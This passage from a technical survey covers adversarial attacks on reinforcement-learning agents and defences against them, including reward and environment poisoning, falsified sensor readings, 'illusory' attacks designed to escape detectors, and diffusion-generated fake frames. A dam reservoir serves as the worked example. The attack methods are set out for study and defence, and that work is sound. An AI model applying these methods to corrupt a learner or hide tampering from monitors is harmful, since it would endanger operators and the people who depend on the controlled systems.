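Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, study attacks on an offline learner. The learner averages the recorded rewards for each state and action, estimates the transition probabilities from the recorded state changes, and computes the best policy for the resulting model. The adversary can read the whole dataset and knows how the learner makes its estimates, but can alter only the rewards.

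Ma and colleagues prove that an adversary with these powers can teach the learner any target policy, as long as the dataset contains every action in every state. Their simplest example has two states and two actions, with a reward of 1 for staying put and 0 for moving. The adversary wants the agent always to move and wants moving to look better by a margin of 1. The smallest set of changes that achieves this, measured by the sum of their squares, swaps the two rewards, which means rewriting all four records in the dataset.

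They also give upper and lower bounds on how much the attacker must change the rewards. Both bounds are proportional to the sum of the margin and how much worse the target policy is than the one the learner would otherwise have chosen. Teaching a mildly bad policy therefore takes less change than teaching a disastrous one, if the original rewards reflect the disaster. The upper bound on the total change grows in proportion to the number of records.

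The other system that Ma and colleagues attack is a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control engineering that steers a linear system so as to minimise a quadratic cost. An adversary can teach it only policies that are optimal for some quadratic cost. Huang and colleagues describe a simulated vehicle of this kind, which an adversary steers to a place of its choosing by slightly altering the rewards. This example is their best support for the claim that such attacks take very little effort.

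The regulator also helps separate the weaknesses of learning from those of control. Ordinarily an engineer writes its cost function by hand, so there are no recorded rewards to poison. Ma and colleagues' version is vulnerable because it estimates the cost function from records that someone else can edit. It is vulnerable even if it never explores, updates its policy in service or exchanges live signals with anything.

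### Steering a live learner

Attacks on a live learner must alter rewards as they arrive. Zhang and colleagues give limits for an adversary who can change each reward by at most Δ. In the reservoir, with costs treated as negative rewards, the agent eventually learns the correct policy at every level if Δ is below about 0.38. If Δ is below 3.53, the adversary cannot enforce an overflow, which is Huang and Zhu's result without requiring the falsification to be consistent. Above about 31.8, Zhang and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a simple attack works. For consistent falsification, the exact threshold is 17.66.

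The simple attack always gives the same false reward for the same state and action. It can be very slow, because the agent has to come across each relevant situation by chance before it can learn the wrong lesson about it. Zhang and colleagues use a chain of states along which the agent moves left or right. The time random exploration takes to cover such a chain can grow exponentially with the number of states.

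A faster attack adapts to what the agent currently believes. The adversary picks one target state at a time, starting with the most distant, and falsifies rewards to lead the agent there and teach it the desired action. It then moves on to a nearer state without undoing what the agent has learned. In environments such as grids, where random wandering reaches all the states reasonably quickly, the number of steps the attack needs grows only polynomially with the number of states. The guarantee requires large false rewards and very few target states, roughly the logarithm of the total number of states.

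This adversary must know the environment and the learning algorithm, and must see the agent's table of Q-values at every step. Reading the table directly would require access to the agent's memory, and anyone with that access may have easier ways to do harm. But an eavesdropper who saw every signal from the start, and knew the initial table and the step sizes, could recompute the table by applying the same updates. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) describes attacks that need no knowledge of the algorithm or the environment. These attacks aim only to make the agent perform badly, and the evidence for them is mainly experimental.

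Some environments can't be poisoned without large total changes to the rewards, even when the learner has no defences. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for whether an environment is attackable, meaning that the total change an adversary needs to make grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. The test applies to linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features of each state and action. It checks whether some set of false rewards makes the adversary's target policy clearly best while leaving the rewards for the target actions true. If so, the adversary has to change rewards only when the agent departs from that policy, which a competent learner does less and less often.

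Raising the cost of opening the reservoir's valve follows the same principle. The false costs are large, but the adversary needs them only when the agent opens the valve at the wrong levels, which happens less and less often. Lowering the overflow penalty takes smaller false costs, but the adversary needs one at every step when the valve is shut and the reservoir is full. An attack can therefore be small in total even when every false signal is large.

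The test fails when features make the rewards depend on one another. If an agent assumes that reward is proportional to speed, for example, the true reward at one speed fixes the rewards at all the others, leaving the adversary nothing to adjust. Any successful attack then requires an amount of tampering proportional to the length of training. A table like the reservoir's lacks this protection because each entry is independent. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also apply their test to deep reinforcement learning by fitting a linear model to the environment. The test predicted well which of their environments were hard to poison, but they warn that its guarantee for the fitted model may not hold for the original environment.

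### Changing the environment itself

An adversary can leave the rewards alone and change where actions lead. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020) analyses tampering with both rewards and transition probabilities, and concludes that an adversary can easily teach any target policy under mild conditions. A shorter version, *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), notes that the same mathematics describes a well-meaning teacher designing lessons for a learner.

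In the attack on transitions that Huang and colleagues describe, the adversary looks for the smallest change to the transition probabilities that makes the target policy better than every policy differing from it in a single state. The adversary cannot reduce any probability below a set fraction of its original value. Huang and colleagues assume that the adversary knows nearly everything about the environment, which they call a stringent assumption.

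The reservoir shows how demanding such an attack can be. Shutting the valve at the maximum level has a cost 35 higher than opening it. With β = 0.8, the agent will shut it only if the water levels that follow are worth at least 43.75 (35/0.8) more than those that follow opening it. In Huang and Zhu's model, the best and worst levels differ in value by about 8. Even with complete control over the water, an adversary could not raise that difference above 50.

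In one arrangement that works, shutting the valve lowers the water to the middle level, where it stays and earns money forever, while opening the valve empties the reservoir for good. Nobody could arrange this in a real valley, but anyone who could edit a simulator could do it in a few lines of code. Shutting the valve would be harmless in the simulator, and the reservoir would overflow only after engineers had installed the policy on a real dam without testing it elsewhere.

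### Learners that withstand corruption

Ordinary Q-learning uses every reward as received, but a learner can limit the effect of extreme ones. Maity and Mitra's 2024 algorithm keeps the past rewards for each state and action, uses one half of them to set cut-offs for extreme values, and clips the other half to those cut-offs before averaging. A reward of −299 among hundreds of rewards near 1 then has little influence. Their 2025 version handles the more realistic case in which the agent visits one state at a time, and adds a second check that discards averages outside a plausible range.

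These algorithms learn almost as fast as ordinary Q-learning does on clean data, but their Q-values retain an error of order σ√ε/(1 − β), where ε is the probability that each reward is corrupt and σ measures the natural noise in the rewards. Maity and Mitra prove in the 2025 paper that no algorithm can do better in general. When honest rewards occasionally take extreme values, an adversary can imitate those extremes and make one environment look exactly like another with different Q-values. If honest rewards have no noise, as in the reservoir, the learner can avoid this error by taking the median of the rewards for each action, which is exactly right as long as more than half are honest.

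*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) extends the guarantee to an adversary who also falsifies the reports the agent receives of which state came next. The algorithm collects a long batch of experience, makes a robust estimate from it, and updates the table once per batch. The new method also removes a weakness of the 2025 version, whose guarantee became worse if the agent rarely tried some action in some state. When only rewards are corrupted, the remaining error now matches the theoretical minimum. The analysis requires that no more than about 8% of signals be corrupted.

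All three papers restrict when the adversary can act. In the 2025 and 2026 papers, an independent random draw determines whether the adversary can corrupt each signal. In the 2024 paper, the adversary chooses the moments to corrupt, but each moment provides a sample of every action in every state. The adversary cannot concentrate on one action in either case, as a real adversary would have good reason to do, so most of the evidence about each action stays uncorrupted.

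Suppose the reservoir agent follows the correct policy but tries the other action one time in ten. It then shuts the valve at the maximum level in about 1.6% of its steps. An adversary who falsified only the signals from those steps would at first corrupt few signals overall, but would control everything the agent learned about overflows. Neither a median nor a trimmed average can help when all the evidence about an action is false. Huang and Zhu describe this kind of consistent falsification.

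Another line of work lets the adversary choose when to interfere but limits C, the total corruption of losses and transitions. It measures performance by regret, the extra loss the learner incurs during training compared with the best policy. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) summarises the main result, which is that a learner can keep its regret over K episodes to about √K + C, ignoring factors that do not depend on K. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do substantially better.

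A guarantee of this kind protects against the attacks that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues describe, which need little tampering. To mislead such a learner badly in nearly every episode, the adversary must increase its total tampering in proportion to K, whereas an undefended learner may need only occasional tampering to stay misled. But if the adversary can sustain that much tampering, C grows as fast as K and the guarantee no longer provides a useful bound.

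Researchers have since improved these results without removing that limit. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves a bound in which corruption adds only about √(UC) to regret. U is smaller when the best action is clearly better than the rest, but it grows with the fourth power of the number of states, so the bound is of little use for a large system unless training is extremely long. These analyses also usually calculate regret from the losses the learner was given, including false ones, so they can understate the true damage.

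*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (October 2026) settled an open question about a simpler problem, with only one state, in which the uncorrupted rewards may also change over time. For actions described by d features, the regret over T rounds is about d√T + dC, where C is the total corruption. The second term matches a known lower bound, so even with a single state, no algorithm can avoid regret that grows in proportion to C.

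Therefore, none of these guarantees covers an adversary who falsifies the overflow cost on every visit. The agent has no accurate evidence about that action to compare with the false signals. An engineer can supply such evidence from outside, for instance by having the agent compute the cost of an overflow from a trusted water gauge.

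## Proofs about false observations, delays and altered actions

A trusted water gauge protects what the reservoir agent learns, but the agent still needs the gauge after training to decide when to open the valve. Even if the learned policy is correct and frozen, an adversary who falsifies the readings can choose which of the policy's actions the agent takes.

The standard model of this situation is the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied false rewards.) The model adds to an ordinary Markov decision process an adversary ν, who replaces each true state s with a reading ν(s), and a set B(s) of the readings the adversary may use. These are usually states close to s, such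 as positions within the error of a GPS receiver. The agent chooses its action based on the reading, while the cost and the next state depend on the true state.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) points out that a false reading does harm only if it changes the action. The correct reservoir policy shuts the valve only at the minimum level, so reporting a full reservoir as "middle" leaves the valve open, but reporting it as "minimum" shuts the valve.

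### A full reservoir that reads empty

Huang and Zhu studied false costs, but their figures can also be used to calculate the effect of false readings. With true readings, the total discounted cost from the maximum level is −26.6. If the adversary always reports "minimum" at that level, the valve stays shut and the reservoir overflows at every step, which raises the total to 30/(1 − 0.8) = 150.

Now suppose that each reading at the maximum level is false with probability p, independently of the others, and that all other readings are true. Let F, M and E be the expected totals from the maximum, middle and minimum levels. The correct policy gives

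M = −10 + 0.8 × (0.1F + 0.2M + 0.7E)

E = 0.8 × (0.1F + 0.5M + 0.4E)

and these two equations reduce to M = −19.59 + 0.286F. At the maximum level the valve is shut with probability p and open otherwise, so

F = p × (30 + 0.8F) + (1 − p) × (−5 + 0.8 × (0.3F + 0.7M))

Substituting for M gives F = (45.97p − 15.97)/(0.6 − 0.4p).

| False readings at the maximum level | Total discounted cost |
|---|---|
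| None | −26.6 |
| One in ten, at random | −20.3 |
| Half, at random | 17.5 |
| Only the next one | 8.7 |
| Only the next three | 59.6 |
| All | 150 |

The agent loses 6.3 when one reading in ten is falsified, less than 4% of the 176.6 it loses when every reading is false. After an isolated false reading, the next true one opens the valve again, and the water usually falls. When every reading is false, the water never falls, so each false reading leaves the conditions for the next one in place.

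The occasional attack looks mild partly because the penalty for an overflow in the model is only 30 and the reservoir then recovers. With one false reading in ten, the reservoir still overflows on about one step in 73. If a single overflow destroyed the dam, the occasional attack would be enough. When a system cannot recover from the harm, an adversary needs only one well-timed success rather than a persistent attack.

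How much a wrong action affects later steps depends on the state. At the maximum level, the agent loses 35.3 from a single false reading, 35 of it in that step. At the minimum level, opening and shutting the valve both have an immediate cost of 0, but if the valve is opened, the reservoir fails to refill and the agent loses 3.8 in later income. If the adversary always reports "middle" at the minimum level, the valve stays open permanently and the agent earns nothing instead of 19.1. An operator who checked each step's cost against the reservoir's true level and valve position would find every figure correct.

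### The adversary's own learning problem

Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the most harmful false readings for a fixed policy amounts to solving a Markov decision process. The adversary observes the true state, its actions are the readings it can send, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. The adversary can therefore use the same planning and learning methods as the agent.

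In the reservoir, the adversary's best attack is to report "minimum" at every level. The valve then stays shut, and the reservoir fills and stays full. The totals are 150 from the maximum level, 114.7 from the middle and 85.1 from the minimum, where the reading is true. If the limit B(s) allows the gauge to be wrong by only one level, the adversary cannot get the valve shut at the maximum. Its best attack is then to report "minimum" at the middle level, which removes nearly all the income (the total from a full reservoir is −0.2) but never causes an overflow.

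*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to an adversary who can change the state, the observation, the action and the reward, in any combination. It divides each step into four moments, one for each signal, and includes in the adversary's state whatever has already happened within the step. The resulting problem is only polynomially larger than the original, so an adversary who knows the environment and the policy can compute the best attack efficiently. An adversary who knows neither can learn the best attack by trying attacks on the victim.

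Both versions require the adversary to see the true state at every step. An intruder who controls a gauge has this information because they receive the true reading, but someone who shines a laser at a camera from the roadside may not have it.

### Whether a best defence exists

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is at least as good as every other policy in every state. Zhang and colleagues show that there may be no such policy once an adversary falsifies the readings, at least among policies that use only the current reading. Their example has three states in a ring and two actions, stay and move on. Moving gives a reward of 1 in the first state, staying gives 1 in the other two, and all other choices give 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy without an adversary has a value of 100 from every state.

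If the adversary can report any state as any other, that policy earns nothing. In the first state the adversary reports the second, so the agent stays; in the other two states it reports the first, so the agent moves. An agent that ignores its readings and tosses a coin earns 50 from every state, and the adversary can't change that. An agent that always stays earns 100 from the second and third states but 0 from the first.

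No policy can be best from every state. To guarantee 100 from the second state, an agent must stay regardless of what it observes. It then earns 0 from the first state, where an agent that chooses by coin toss earns 50.

The reservoir involves the same kind of choice. An agent that always leaves the valve open has a total of −16.5 when it starts at the maximum level, whatever the gauge shows. That is better than following the gauge if more than about 15% of the readings at that level are false. When it starts at the minimum level, however, this agent never earns anything. Shutting the valve at random one time in ten improves the total from the minimum level to −2.6 but worsens the total from the maximum level to −11.8, so the designer has to decide which starting level matters more.

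Finding a good defence can also be computationally hard. McMahan and colleagues show that the general problem is NP-hard when the adversary can falsify observations, even if an approximate answer is enough. No known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time. This difficulty applies to large problems, and it does not prevent an engineer from finding a defence for a small one, such as a three-level reservoir.

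*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more hopeful answer. It assumes that the adversary can replace a state only with one that has the same best action, and proves that the ordinary best policy is then also the best defence. This follows almost directly from the assumption, because such a false reading never changes what a perfect agent does. The paper argues that the assumption nearly always holds in complex tasks with continuous states, since it fails only in states close to a boundary where the best action changes.

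That argument is strongest when the allowed errors are small. Even then, an adversary can wait for the agent to reach a boundary, and some controllers, such as thermostats, spend much of their time near one.

The paper also explains why trained networks fail although a perfect agent would not. Ordinary training reduces the average error in the Q-values over the states the agent visits. A network can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong at a few points, and an adversary looks for those points. Li and colleagues therefore train on an approximation of the largest error instead of the average. On this account, the weakness comes from the network's imperfect approximation of the right policy, so better training could remove it without making the agent worse in normal use. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), the follow-up to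 the state-adversarial model, alternates between training an attacker and training the agent, so that the agent practises against an opponent that improves with it.

### False readings that look normal

The permanent attack on the reservoir has its own weakness, since a simple check on the readings would soon raise an alarm. When the reservoir really is at the minimum level and the valve is shut, the level stays there with probability 0.4, so the probability of five such repeats in a row is about 1%.

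Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, study adversaries who avoid this. They compare two probability distributions over whole sequences of observations and actions: ρ, which the agent expects in normal operation, and ρ_ν, which it meets under attack. An attack is ε-illusory if it does as much harm as possible while keeping

KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ ε

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how easily a statistical test can tell two distributions apart. The illusion is perfect when the divergence is zero, because then no test on the agent's own observations and actions can do better than guessing.

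The simplest example lasts one step. The environment starts in a rare state with probability 1/3 or a common one with probability 2/3, and the right action depends on which. Without an attack, the agent's expected return is 1. An adversary who always reports the wrong state cuts it to 0, but the agent then observes the rare state two times in three instead of one in three. Each observation of the rare state doubles the odds that an attack is under way, and each observation of the common state halves them, so under attack the odds double about every three episodes and rise a hundredfold in about 20.

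To stay hidden, the adversary must lie every time in the rare state but only half the time in the common one. The agent then observes the two states in the usual proportions. It still acts correctly one time in three and keeps a return of 1/6, which the adversary could have eliminated if it didn't have to stay hidden.

In longer tasks, an adversary can create a perfect illusion by falsifying the first observation and generating all later ones from a simulation that responds to the agent's actions. In the reservoir example, the adversary simulates a second reservoir. Suppose the real one starts full, the simulated one starts at the minimum level, and the agent has no other record of the starting level. If the adversary draws the simulated levels independently of the real ones, the agent's expected total is about 50. This is far worse than −26.6 but well below 150, because the simulated reservoir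 sometimes fills up and the agent then opens the valve. An adversary who matched the draws to the real level would do more damage and be no easier to detect.

Franzmeyer and colleagues measured the price of concealment in four simulated control tasks, where higher rewards are better:

| Task | No attack | Ordinary attack | ε-illusory attack | Perfect illusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 9 | 11 | 30 |
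| Holding a pendulum upright | −189 | −1,387 | −980 | −1,205 |
| Two-legged running robot (HalfCheetah) | 2,595 | −1,644 | −241 | 6 |
| One-legged hopping robot | 958 | −762 | −261 | 679 |

An automatic detector flagged at least 95% of the ordinary attacks and less than 4% of the illusory ones, compared with about 3% of runs without an attack. Hiding the attack barely weakened it with the pole, but with the hopping robot, the perfect illusion removed less than a third of the reward. Ten people who watched videos of the pole and the pendulum marked 81% of the ordinary attacks as suspicious, 32% of the illusory ones and 34% of the normal runs. The group was small, but its judgments were consistent with the detector's results.

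A better detector cannot expose a perfect illusion if it uses the same observations, so defenders need a source of information that the adversary does not control. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent receives no separate reward signal once deployed, but a reservoir's operators could compare the gauge readings with the income from electricity, or look at the spillway.

### Late and missing signals

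A late observation is true but out of date. Huang and colleagues report a 2003 result on agents that see each state a fixed number of steps, d, late. Such an agent can still treat its task as an ordinary Markov decision process if it redefines the state as the last observation and the actions it has taken since. With |S| states and |A| actions, this gives |S| × |A|^d redefined states. The reservoir has 3 states without delay, 6 with a delay of one step and 3,072 with a delay of ten.

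The enlarged state matters because it can change the best action. Suppose the latest reading is one step old and shows the minimum level, and the agent shut the valve in that step. The reservoir is now at the maximum level with probability 0.1, the middle with 0.5 and the minimum with 0.4. The expected immediate cost is 6 for shutting the valve again and −5.5 for opening it. An agent that treats the old reading as current shuts the valve and risks an overflow, as would a hand-written rule that did the same.

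Delay also slows learning. Huang and colleagues describe an algorithm by Lancewicki and colleagues for learning when an adversary decides how many episodes late each episode's costs and observations arrive. The algorithm's regret over T episodes with a total delay of D is of order √T + √D, ignoring logarithmic factors. If everything arrives 100 episodes late, D is 100T and the second term is ten times the first, but the average regret per episode still shrinks towards zero as T grows.

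False feedback is worse than delayed feedback, because the regret bound grows linearly with the total corruption C but only with the square root of the total delay D. A true signal is still useful when it arrives late. However, unlimited delay amounts to jamming, because if the adversary withholds every signal until training ends, D grows with the square of T, √D grows as fast as T, and the bound no longer guarantees anything useful.

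After deployment, jamming does less harm than falsification if the agent can detect missing readings and has a safe default. If the gauge readings stop permanently, a reservoir agent that opens the valve whenever a reading is missing does no worse than −16.5 starting from the maximum level, compared with 150 under permanent false readings. An agent that repeats its last command lacks this protection, because that command may have been to shut the valve. Huang and colleagues leave open whether an adversary could teach an agent a chosen policy by jamming alone.

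### Altered commands

An adversary who intercepts the agent's commands can turn "open" into "shut" without touching the gauge. For a frozen reservoir policy, the damage is again 150 if every command to open at the maximum level fails, and −20.3 if one in ten does. In general, overrides give the adversary somewhat more freedom because they can produce any action that the machinery allows, while false readings can produce only actions that the policy takes for some permitted reading.

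When the adversary cannot falsify observations, the agent knows the true state and can plan around the interference. McMahan and colleagues prove that the defender can then compute the best policy based on the current state in polynomial time.

If every command to open the valve fails at the maximum level, an agent that keeps its old policy has an expected total of 31.3 from the minimum level, because the reservoir eventually fills and then overflows for ever. The best defence is to leave the valve open at the minimum level, which keeps the reservoir empty and the total at 0. This defence is worthwhile once more than about 65% of the commands at the maximum level fail.

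A defence can be easy to compute and still work poorly. The agent can limit the damage from false readings by leaving the valve open. But if its actions are completely overridden once the reservoir is full, the total is 150 under any policy, including a hand-written controller.

If the same override happens during training, it corrupts what the agent learns. At the maximum level, opening and shutting the valve both lead to an overflow, so the agent learns equal Q-values for the two actions. Even after the adversary has gone, these values give a frozen policy no basis for choosing to open the valve rather than shut it.

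### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can do more than a stated amount of harm. For the reservoir, the proof is short. The policy chooses the same action at the maximum and middle levels, so a gauge error of one level can't cause an overflow. A neural network may have millions of possible inputs close to each true one, too many to check one at a time.

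One approach is to bound how much the policy changes. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss from false readings is at most

2 × [1 + β/(1 − β)²] × R × d

where R is the largest possible reward in absolute value and d is the largest difference between the action probabilities for a true state and for a permitted false reading. The difference d runs from 0 to 1. If β = 0.99 and R = 1, the bound is about 19,800 × d. But no policy can lose more than 200 in such a task, so the bound is informative only if d is below about 1%. It gives a good reason to train policies that change little between neighbouring states, which is how its authors use it, but it is too loose to certify much.

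Randomised smoothing gives tighter figures. Li and colleagues credit two groups, Kumar and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, with bringing it to reinforcement learning in 2022. The agent adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before using it. Engineers run the noisy agent many times without an attack and estimate the probability p that it reaches some target, such as keeping a pole upright for a whole episode. If the adversary's changes over the episode have a total Euclidean size of at most B, the agent still reaches the target with probability at least

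Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The noise hides small changes, because the noisy observations look much the same with them as without them. For p = 99%, the guarantee is 91% if B = σ, 63% if B = 2σ and 25% if B = 3σ.

These budgets are small. If σ = 0.2 and the adversary shifts every observation by 0.05, it uses up a budget of σ in 16 steps and of 3σ in 144. Changing every pixel by 1/255 in a single 84 by 84 image, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, gives a total change of 0.33, or more than 1.6σ. Engineers can raise σ to cover larger changes, but the added noise also obscures information the agent needs, so p falls.

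The pixel distance between two images is also a poor measure of how much their content differs. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that changing each pixel by up to 15/255 leaves visible noise in a driving simulator's picture but does not move the pedestrians in it. The paper's attack instead uses a diffusion model, a program that generates images, to produce realistic views that fit the preceding frames. In one, the pedestrians and bicycles at a crossing have disappeared. Such images cut the agents' rewards by more than half despite known defences, though the adversary needed real-time access to the true state and full knowledge of the policy and its defences. A certificate for small changes in brightness remains valid, but it does not cover an image from which a pedestrian has been removed.

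## Attack experiments in games and simulators

Experiments are needed to show how much an attack lowers a particular trained network's performance and whether a particular defence helps, because a proof can only bound the harm from false observations. In a simulator, a researcher can run the same agent with and without an attack and measure the damage as the difference in score. The researcher also decides what the attacker knows and can access. If the attacker has the agent's weights (the numbers that define its neural network) and a live feed of its inputs, the experiment can show that a failure exists and how large it is, but not how often anyone outside a laboratory would get such access.

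### Small changes to the picture

The first experiments used Atari video games. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Sandy Huang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind the 2021 review, altered the frames that trained agents received. They adapted the fast gradient sign method, which other researchers had developed against image classifiers. From a true observation x, the attacker computes

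x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L(x))

where L grows as the network's preferred action becomes less likely. The gradient ∇L shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would make that action less likely. The attacker then shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction. Scores fell sharply, although a person would hardly notice the changes.

In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), Lin and colleagues altered frames only when the agent's network scored one action much higher than the others. This did as much damage as altering every frame, but changed only about a quarter as many.

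*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2023) applies the gradient method to a military simulation built on the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent commands tanks, infantry, mortars, scouts and aircraft. It gains 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and loses 10 for each of its own units lost. The attacker knows the agent's weights and intercepts the map image and unit data sent to it.

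In most cases, a change of ε = 0.05 cut the median reward steeply, though results varied widely from game to game. With ε = 0.1, the agent sent troops to parts of the map with no enemies. Its aircraft, which were critical to winning one of the two scenarios, finished with 2% of their health. Dabholkar and colleagues did not test any defences.

Only one of their agents had learned its task badly, and the attack barely affected it. When they stopped another agent's training early, at a similar level of skill, that agent also resisted the attack. Both agents' networks gave nearly the same output for all inputs close to the true one. An agent that responds little to its observations is hard to deceive, but it also commands poorly. The share of its score that an agent keeps under attack is therefore a misleading measure of robustness unless the score without an attack is reported with it.

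### Pictures that stay plausible

By 2025, defences could cope with many small pixel changes. One of the strongest, DMBP, uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the likely true frame from the frames before it, which removes most of the added noise. Sun and colleagues designed SHIFT, an attack that can erase pedestrians from a scene, to get past such defences.

The attacker first trains an image generator on clean play to produce a plausible next frame from the last four frames and actions. During the attack, the generator builds each false frame from random noise in five steps. At each step, the attacker adjusts the frame to push the agent towards choosing an action with a low Q-value in the true state. A second network, trained to reproduce clean frames, pushes the frame back towards realism.

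SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O starts from the true history and edits the scene, for instance by adding a car to the road that a game character has to cross. SHIFT-I continues from its own earlier false frames, so the agent observes an invented sequence of events.

Sun and colleagues tested both versions on agents trained with a standard algorithm, PPO, in the game of Pong and in a motorway simulator. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and higher is better in both:

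| Attack | Pong, no defence | Pong, denoiser | Motorway, no defence | Motorway, denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 21.0 | 23.3 | 22.5 |
| Small changes to observations | −21.0 | 20.8 | 2.7 | 16.8 |
| SHIFT-O, every step | −21.0 | −12.3 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| SHIFT-O, a quarter of steps | −20.6 | 1.6 | 13.7 | 15.4 |
| SHIFT-I, every step | −21.0 | −20.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

The denoiser removed almost all of the effect of the small changes in Pong and restored most of the score on the motorway. It gave little protection against an invented sequence of frames, because each frame was consistent with the ones before it and the denoiser had nothing to correct.

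Agents that learn Q-values did no better. In AirSim, a driving simulator, an undefended agent scored 40.3 without an attack and 6.2 under SHIFT-I. None of the five defences tested scored higher than 6.2 under the same attack. CAR-DQN, which trains on the largest error in the Q-values as Li and colleagues recommend, scored only 0.6. In this part of the study, Sun and colleagues give no-attack scores only for the undefended agent, so some of the shortfall may be due to the defences rather than the attack.

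The agents scored much higher when they received true frames between the false ones. With the denoiser and SHIFT-O at a quarter of steps, the agent scored 65.4 in the shooting game Doom and 31.0 in the road-crossing game Freeway, compared with 75.4 and 34.1 for an undefended, unattacked agent. The paper also reports severe damage from SHIFT-I at a quarter of steps, but there the quarter counts only the frames meant to cause a bad action. The attacker also replaces the frames in between to keep the false sequence consistent.

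The number of actions an attack changes is a poor measure of the damage it does. In Freeway, rotating the picture by one degree changed 27% of a defended agent's actions and left it with a score of 27.2. SHIFT-O changed 23% of its actions but cut the score to 21.8, because it targeted the damaging mistakes.

Two detectors that look for unusual jumps between frames missed both versions of SHIFT in Freeway, though they caught the larger pixel changes. A third, which looks for traces of diffusion models, recognised at least 95% of ordinary generated frames but less than 5% of SHIFT's. Sun and colleagues trained this detector only on ordinary generated frames, so the test doesn't show how well a detector trained on SHIFT's frames would perform.

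Both versions have a weakness that a defender could use. If SHIFT-O makes a pedestrian vanish between one frame and the next, the sequence no longer makes sense. SHIFT-I avoids such jumps but drifts so far from reality that a single true frame, perhaps from a second camera that the attacker does not control, would expose it. The attack can also process only about five small greyscale images a second on a desktop graphics card.

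### Onions on the counter

An attacker can rearrange an agent's surroundings instead of breaking into its sensor feed. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) studied this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve onion soup. A single agent controlled both cooks. Before the game began, the attacker could place up to three objects, for example an onion or a dish on an empty counter. Every arrangement could arise in normal play, and the agent's observations were accurate.

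The attacker used the agent's weights to estimate which objects would most disturb its usual choices, and left out arrangements that were common in its recorded games. Once the game started, the attacker had no further contact with it. The study covers six kitchens, and the average scores across them are:

| Training | Clear counters | Objects placed at random | Objects placed by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
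| Ordinary | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL, a defence against small input changes | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting positions | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Boosted adversarial training | 418 | 249 | 164 |

Random clutter alone accounts for more than nine-tenths of the ordinary agent's loss. The agent had always started with clear counters, and a few stray onions were enough to disable it. The learned policy has this weakness even without a false signal or an adversary. A hand-written program with a rule for finding free counter space should not have it, although Wang and Liu did not test one.

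An attack can also work without access to the victim's weights. Objects chosen to disrupt one agent also disrupted others that had been trained separately, less than an arrangement tailored to those agents but more than random clutter.

RADIAL did poorly because its defence is narrow. It trains an agent to ignore tiny changes to its inputs, but an onion on a counter is a large, real change. Starting training games from varied positions worked far better and barely reduced performance in an ordinary kitchen.

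### Practising against an attacker

The obvious defence is to train the agent under attack, but a strong enough attack can stop the agent from ever earning a reward, which leaves it nothing to learn from. This problem is peculiar to reinforcement learning. Wang and Liu's boosted adversarial training avoids it in two stages. The agent first learns by imitation to act in a cluttered kitchen roughly as it would in a clear one, which is enough to earn some reward. It then returns to reinforcement learning with a mixture of clear and cluttered starts.

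*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tackles the same problem by limiting the attacker according to how much of the task remains achievable. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the limit. Suppose the best achievable score is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst permitted attack. With α = 0.6, an agent that has adapted to the attack must still be able to score at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68.

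The rule applies separately in every state, so the permitted attack strength varies. The attacker may interfere heavily on open ground, where the agent can recover from a mistake, but must interfere less on a narrow bridge that the agent has to cross. Nobody can calculate these limits exactly for a large task, so a second network estimates how much reward the agent would still get at each attack strength.

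The paper's experiments use HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner, and alter only the agent's observations. Agents trained against a fixed attack strength withstood attacks of that strength but did worse against much weaker or stronger ones. Training against random strengths protected agents across a wider range. The agent trained with α = 0.6 did better than the random-strength agents without an attack and at every strength tested, over three training runs per setting.

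In this kind of training, it is realistic to give the attacker full access, because the engineers who run the attack own the agent. It is unclear whether the protection extends to attacks the agent was not trained against. The HalfCheetah attacks all made changes of limited size to a list of sensor readings, and none generated a plausible scene as SHIFT does.

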